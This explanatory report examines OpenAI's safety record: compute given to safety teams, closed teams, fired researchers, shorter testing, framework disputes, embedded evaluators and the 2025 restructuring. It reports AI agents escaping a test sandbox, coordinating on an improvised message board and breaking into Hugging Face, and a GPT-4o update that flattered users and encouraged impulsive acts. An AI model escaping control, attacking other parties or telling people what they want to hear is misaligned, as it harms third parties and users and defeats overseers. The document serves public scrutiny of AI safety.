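OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more before the next review could request extra, known as "flex" compute. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its regular budget was nowhere near 20% and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

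The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling AI smarter than themselves. But one source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board failed to remove Altman. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more chips, never returned to work after that week. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was refusing the team computing power even while Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was chief scientist and sat on the board.

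These sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike publicly described the same shortage. Their accounts are strong evidence that the team received far less than it had reason to expect. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and other teams' work might count toward the promise.

### Why the team closed

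Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said his disagreements with OpenAI's leaders had reached a breaking point, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024).

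Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They planned to focus much more on testing models already in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers can't test a safety method on a model that doesn't exist yet. But it favours research that helps with the next release over research that may be useful years later. The plan also did not address the complaint about chips.

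### Closed teams and transferred work

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the 2025 restructuring, counts four dissolved safety teams. OpenAI disputes the last one.

| Date | Team | Where the people or work went | What OpenAI or the team's leader said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI reassigned the staff | It would concentrate on testing models in development |
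| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Some work went to the chief economist | The team's leader explained the change as he left |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI reassigned the staff | It confirmed that they had new roles |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Existing teams took over separate risks | It had not disbanded the team, and safety needed "deeper integration" with model development |

A team's work can continue elsewhere after the team is closed. To tell whether OpenAI ended the work or transferred it, outsiders would need to know whether people were still doing the same research, who was responsible for it and what resources they had.

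The Superalignment team is the clearest case of a real closure. Its staff stayed at OpenAI, but the company said it was moving away from the kind of research the team was created to do.

There is less evidence about the next two teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said some of its work would move to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but he did not say what the other staff would do (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had described Mission Alignment's job as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". When it closed that team, it made the leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Achiam left that July.

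OpenAI seems to have transferred the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a team working on healthcare in April 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under its internal Safety Advisory Group.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given biological and cyber risks to different teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to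 CTech, Brockman said the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

Earlier in July, OpenAI had also placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that WIRED obtained, writing that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". When a company releases models more often, its safety teams need more people or computing power to give each one the same attention.

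Combining safety with research could help, because safety staff who work beside a model's developers can find problems while there is still time to change the training. But it also makes one executive responsible for both making models more capable and making them safe. If both groups want the same chips, a separate head of safety can take the disagreement to the chief executive. Under the new arrangement, Jain reports to Glaese, who can settle such a dispute without anyone more senior hearing about it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) noted that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

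Several other safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. OpenAI was also replacing its head of revenue, so not all of the turnover was in safety. A team can lose experience and influence when someone leaves, but a departure does not show that OpenAI cut the team's budget.

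### How pay could discourage criticism

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said the company could take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they publicly disparaged it or acknowledged that this clause existed. Employees who refused to sign also risked losing their equity. These terms went further than the general release of legal claims in the 2023 Aestas agreement, because someone who gives up legal claims against a company can still speak publicly about it.

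After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was already changing the paperwork. He added that former employees worried about agreements they had signed could ask him to fix them. OpenAI withdrew the terms that year.

The clause could have discouraged people from speaking out even if, as Altman said, OpenAI had never enforced it. Someone with most of their savings in OpenAI equity could not have known that the company would never use it. Some of the people who told Kahn about the refused computing requests stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity. The lack of public complaints before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that safety staff were satisfied.

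### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate a serious failure that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

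OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what each person had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

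The three gave separate explanations. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

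Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so people could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had checked with his managers. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's account is too general for outsiders to check. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in defending themselves. They say in their letter that OpenAI was writing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still have broken a rule that his managers thought was clear.

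The three wrote in their letter that, until their dismissal, OpenAI had encouraged employees to raise concerns and consult outside experts, and that 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They worried that their colleagues would now be afraid to speak up. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outsiders and to keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company.

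They addressed the letter to three oversight groups, including the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which had no publicly known staff of its own to investigate the dispute. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

### The missing figures

The best public estimate of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he lost trust in its leaders. He told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so by his figures these researchers fell from about 4% of its staff to less than 1%.

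Kokotajlo's estimate covers only one kind of safety work and leaves out people who made ChatGPT safer for its current users. OpenAI may have hired many more of them as its business grew. The estimate also stops in 2024, before most of the reorganisations and the company's growth to thousands of employees.

OpenAI has not published yearly figures for its safety staff or the computing power they use. To show whether safety research got what it was promised, the figures would have to separate research on future systems from routine product testing and use the same definitions each year. OpenAI would also have to disclose how much computing power the Superalignment promise covered and how much of it researchers had used. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI for specific numbers on a narrower matter, its support for the Safety and Security Committee, so that the public could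 track them over time.

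## Did OpenAI shorten safety testing to launch sooner?

The best evidence that OpenAI shortened safety testing to launch sooner concerns o3, a model it released in April 2025. Few people have said publicly how long testers had before other launches. The evidence about those launches is mostly about what OpenAI tested for, how it responded to testers' doubts, and how it interpreted its own safety rules.

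### What happens before a release

OpenAI runs several kinds of checks before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests use large sets of questions to measure how well the model does maths, writes code and holds a conversation. Other automated tests cover requests from people who want to do harm, and a bad enough result can block the launch. OpenAI also tests whether its most advanced models could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

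People then look for problems that the automated tests miss. Red-teamers, who may be staff or outsiders, try to make the model misbehave. Experienced model designers also talk to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Outside organisations and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes also test some models, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*.

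An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results for severe risks. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release, and its chair testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. For big launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results.

OpenAI can run most automated tests quickly if it uses enough chips, but testing by people takes longer. Red-teamers have to invent new ways to attack a model, and outside organisations may have to adapt their own tests to it. If anyone finds a serious problem, developers need time to fix it and repeat the tests. A short deadline therefore hurts the search for unforeseen problems most.

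### From six months to days

Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days to examine o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, whose sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI.

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight unnamed sources, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their assessments and that testing had become less thorough.

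METR, an outside tester, made a similar complaint publicly. It wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with an earlier model, o1. It added that longer tests usually give more complete results, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR depends on OpenAI for early access to its models, so it had little to gain by exaggerating.

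The comparison with GPT-4 may overstate the cut in testing time, because testers who had already examined o1 could reuse some of their methods on o3. But that would probably not reduce six months of work to a few days, and o3 was also more capable, so more could go wrong.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published seven months after o3, that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". An outside tester with only a few days can check a model for known problems, but will struggle to find one that the company has overlooked.

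By 2026 some outside testers had more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the model's unedited written reasoning). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risks. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Although better access helps testers do good work in the time they have, the approval rule makes it harder for everyone else to know whether they had enough time.

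Mark Chen acknowledged in a July 2026 memo that OpenAI was still releasing models quickly. The employees whom executives overruled on GPT-5.2 had also wanted more time, but to improve the model rather than to test it for dangers.

### Could automation explain the shorter tests?

A company can shorten its tests without learning less about the model if computers can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks.

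Some parts of safety testing can be reused or run in parallel, as in the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a biology test for which the company rewrote 108 questions about laboratory procedures, each containing a serious mistake that the model had to find and fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs also answered questions to provide a human score for comparison. OpenAI needed the scientists only once and can reuse the questions for every later model. In a hacking test, the model attempted each challenge 16 times, and computers can run those attempts at the same time.

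OpenAI acknowledges what such tests leave out. Its simulated computer networks have no defenders who might notice an attack, and they lack the clutter of real networks, which makes the right route easier to find. The hacking challenges don't measure whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign against a real target.

Automated tests also tend to be more useful for clearing a weak model than for judging a strong one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about how it complies with AI safety laws, says that the company first runs "scalable evaluations". Some of these can rule out dangerous ability in a model, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. To settle the question, OpenAI considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations".

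So automation saves the most time on models that are well short of the danger level. As models get closer to it, they need more of the slow work, and total testing time could rise even as each automated test gets faster. Automation is a good reason to spend less time testing a minor update than GPT-4, but a poor reason to give outside experts only days with o3, because those experts are mainly useful for work that computers can't yet do.

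### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In the same month that it released o3, OpenAI also released an update that had passed its automated tests and pleased the users who tried it. It began withdrawing the update within four days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

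Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related questions, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. None of that work had yet produced a test that a model had to pass before release.

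OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was confirming people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

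Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since OpenAI carried out its usual checks and mentions neither a deadline nor a rival's launch in its account. But it had no test for sycophancy, and it trusted users' approval over the judgement of its experts. That choice had a commercial side, because an A/B test measures how much people like and use a product, and a company that needs growth wants both to go up. Sycophancy can itself improve a model's results on such a test.

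OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. Previously it had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what people found when they talked to a model.
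- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These were substantial changes, and OpenAI was unusually frank about who had ignored what. But the temptation to rely on the same kind of feedback remained. In his "code red" memo that December, Altman asked for better use of it.

### The Preparedness Framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

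OpenAI's written rules for the most serious dangers are called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses it to track models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI's own improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any of these needs particular safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it further until it has suitable safeguards.

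The current version, from April 2025, also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable protections. This has some logic, since one company's caution achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But it could also let the least careful company influence the standards of the others.

The first big argument over the framework came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 while trying to regain its lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Three hacking skills mattered for that rating: finding useful flaws in software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. Earlier models had fallen short in at least one, and the previous Codex model had failed on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold on all three. OpenAI had no definitive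 proof that the model was that dangerous but couldn't rule out the possibility, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI also limited the launch. Paying ChatGPT users could write and test code with the model, but the company held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. Vetted security professionals could apply for more access, as Fortune (2026) reported. These limits probably cost OpenAI some early sales.

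The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this wasn't enough. The framework also requires safeguards against a High-risk model acting on its own in harmful ways, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them. That could be illegal under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, which requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines could run into millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

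OpenAI answered that these extra safeguards were needed only if a model was both High in cybersecurity and able to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no "long-range autonomy" in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure about autonomy either, because an earlier, weaker model had come first in worldwide tests of how well AI completes tasks by itself. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

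OpenAI was much more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It couldn't rule out dangerous hacking skills, so it assumed that the model had them. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model didn't have enough to matter. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have had to add the disputed safeguards or delay the launch.

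OpenAI says the model completed its full testing process, and critics mainly complained about what should have happened after the tests. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI interpreted its rules in its own favour than that it shortened testing.

### A second, narrower framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's rules for advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including in ways that go beyond what the law requires.

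Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the old one. These are some of the differences it listed:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
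| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The newer framework covers some subjects in more detail, including models escaping human control and the use of AI to manipulate people. For manipulation, though, OpenAI expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release rather than testing beforehand.

In its February complaint, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the set of promises that SB 53 required OpenAI to keep. OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under that law. If regulators accept this, OpenAI would probably be in much less legal trouble for breaking only the stricter Preparedness Framework, although SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

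Every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the European safety report on its most capable models, but it won't think an update is necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is especially convenient for a company that launches models often.

OpenAI had promised to review the older framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it hadn't updated the text for 17 months. It had also left out the safeguards for Critical models, planning to add them before any model became that capable. Then it decided that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The new rules weren't ready, so OpenAI had to choose its precautions as it went along.

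OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra until it had stronger security, and said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power, according to Fortune (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI accepting a delay for safety, but the pause came only after its models had broken into another company.

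### Did poor testing cause harm?

That break-in happened during testing, months before the public could have used some of the models involved. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents exploited a flaw in the software to reach the internet. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code over a weekend in July 2026.

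OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the hacking tests three days later. OpenAI was not running the systems that read the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on these tests. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

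In a letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said that the company had "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was secure or isolated. More days of testing would not have helped. If anything, OpenAI ran too many tests before checking that it could run them safely. The quick restart in July is consistent with OpenAI being in a hurry, but nobody has shown that a launch date was the reason.

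California's AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Harm to ChatGPT's users is harder to connect to any one decision about testing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the sycophancy episode after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that the recent deaths of young people who had used the chatbot were "unacceptable", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

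The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit as defendants as well as the business. It alleges that OpenAI used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings about possible harms, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). To decide whether rushed tests had injured someone, a court would need to know what longer tests would have found and whether OpenAI would have acted on the findings. OpenAI released the sycophantic update even though some testers had noticed that something was wrong.

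| Model | Time for testing | Quality of testing | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | No complaint in this source | None in this source | The Decoder |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Less thorough, according to unnamed testers | Not shown | The Decoder; TechTwisted |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not given | No test for sycophancy; experts' doubts overruled | The model encouraged anger and impulsive actions | OpenAI |
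| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Staff wanted longer to improve the model | Not shown | Not shown | The Wall Street Journal |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Not given | Full process, according to OpenAI; critics dispute the safeguards | Not shown | Nolan |
| Models in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Not given | The test environment was not secure | Break-in at another company | Not For Private Gain |

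The clearest evidence of shortened tests comes from cases other than the two with the clearest harm. Longer testing might have helped with o3, but OpenAI would have needed a different test for sycophancy and better security for its hacking agents.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside testers usually receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier. A company may use a model internally for a long time before selling it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

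Altman promised something very close to this on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations as its first "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, that models have tried to undermine it, and that OpenAI's monitors would miss such attempts. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

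The fourth, a nonprofit called Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Its staff will have six weeks from early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning and use at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not give Transluce employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse their requests for more information. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only used inside OpenAI. But Transluce takes no payment, will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will send its full findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

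Other researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that there were no standards yet for this kind of work. It expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

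Apollo Research can also publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand cuts simply because a finding makes it look bad, and the assessors can explain how any cuts affected their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

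*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Six weeks at Transluce's level of access is well short of that. It is still much longer than the few days testers reportedly had with o3, and assessors who start during training don't depend on the launch date for their time. But Transluce's published terms don't allow it to delay a launch, so OpenAI could release a model before the assessors have finished. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

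## What did the 2025 restructuring change, and why did nonprofit control survive?

Transluce will send its findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because the nonprofit still oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended this oversight. In October 2025, it completed a different restructuring, which gave investors the ordinary shares they wanted but left the nonprofit in control.

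### The plan for a separate charity

By early October 2024, the press was reporting that OpenAI wanted to change its structure. OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leaders and staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

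The nonprofit would have become very rich but had no more power over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder. Its new work also had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors on that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In 2025 it also had to complete a restructuring to secure the large investment led by SoftBank. Fortune (2024) expected a conventional structure to remove both the limits on investors' returns and the rule that denied them the financial benefits of AGI.

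OpenAI gave two further reasons: under the existing structure, the board could not directly consider investors' interests, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. The first was true, but in 2019 OpenAI had presented the same restriction as a protection for the public.

The price was also in dispute. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October and were discussing a valuation of $340 billion, so the stake would have been between about 9% and 19% of the company.

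### Who opposed it

Some former employees were among the first critics. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights. Brundage also worried that a well-funded charity would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to guide product decisions, including pricing and safety measures. Jan Leike, the former head of alignment, also criticised the plan.

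In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. They argued that control over how AGI is developed was so important to the nonprofit's mission that giving it up would violate its directors' duty to the public.

Their argument depends on the charity's purpose, which is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Controlling a company that is trying to build AGI is a direct way to do this. A charity that funded medical research could have sold its control of OpenAI at a fair price and spent the proceeds on laboratories, but it is hard to see what the nonprofit could have bought that would have served its own mission as well.

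Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, also tried to take it over. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to appoint and remove the company's directors, and suggested that these might be a defence against Musk's bid. It added that companies often use such powers to entrench their founders. OpenAI was therefore considering keeping some nonprofit control three months before it announced that it would, and partly for reasons that had little to do with its mission.

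### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still intended to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that the company had spent months trying to end the nonprofit's control.

Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice said more bluntly that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

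Jennings had opened her review the previous October. As the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, she could have gone to court to stop a deal that abandoned the mission or sold the nonprofit's rights too cheaply. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for months, and OpenAI needed it to secure new investment. The hurry to raise money probably made OpenAI more willing to compromise with the attorneys general.

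The attorneys general also had reasons to compromise. The introduction to OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General mentions the company's thousands of jobs in the state and its contribution of more than $1 billion to the state's economy, alongside the duties of charities. In the first numbered term, OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in California, as far as its directors' duties allow. Bonta may not have given up anything for this promise, but he was negotiating with one of the state's most valuable employers.

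Altman said the compromise was also good enough for investors to be "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The December plan would have ended both the profit caps and nonprofit control. Investors needed the caps removed much more than they needed nonprofit control to end, while the attorneys general were most concerned about the loss of that control. OpenAI could satisfy both groups by removing only the caps, which helps explain why nonprofit control survived.

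In his letter to employees, Altman argued that caps had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. His argument is only partly convincing, because if competition prevents any one company from earning enormous profits, investors would rarely reach their caps and would lose little by accepting them. But OpenAI also competes for investors, and its rivals could offer shares with no limit on returns.

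OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general are the best-supported explanation for the reversal, because both sides mentioned them. Campaigners gave the attorneys general legal arguments and public support. Musk's contribution is harder to judge, because OpenAI had good reason not to credit him.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case came to trial in spring 2026, after OpenAI had completed the restructuring. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked for Altman to be removed from the board.

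After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations.

The deadline for suing depended on the claim. For the first claim, OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed the federal lawsuit. The American Bazaar gives the dates for the other two claims as August 2022 and November 2021. Musk had complained publicly about Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, so jurors might have thought he knew enough to sue earlier.

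The jurors did not decide whether the founders' early promises to Musk had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had enriched themselves unfairly. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, as The Decoder (2026) noted. OpenAI won the case, but the court did not rule that its conduct had been lawful.

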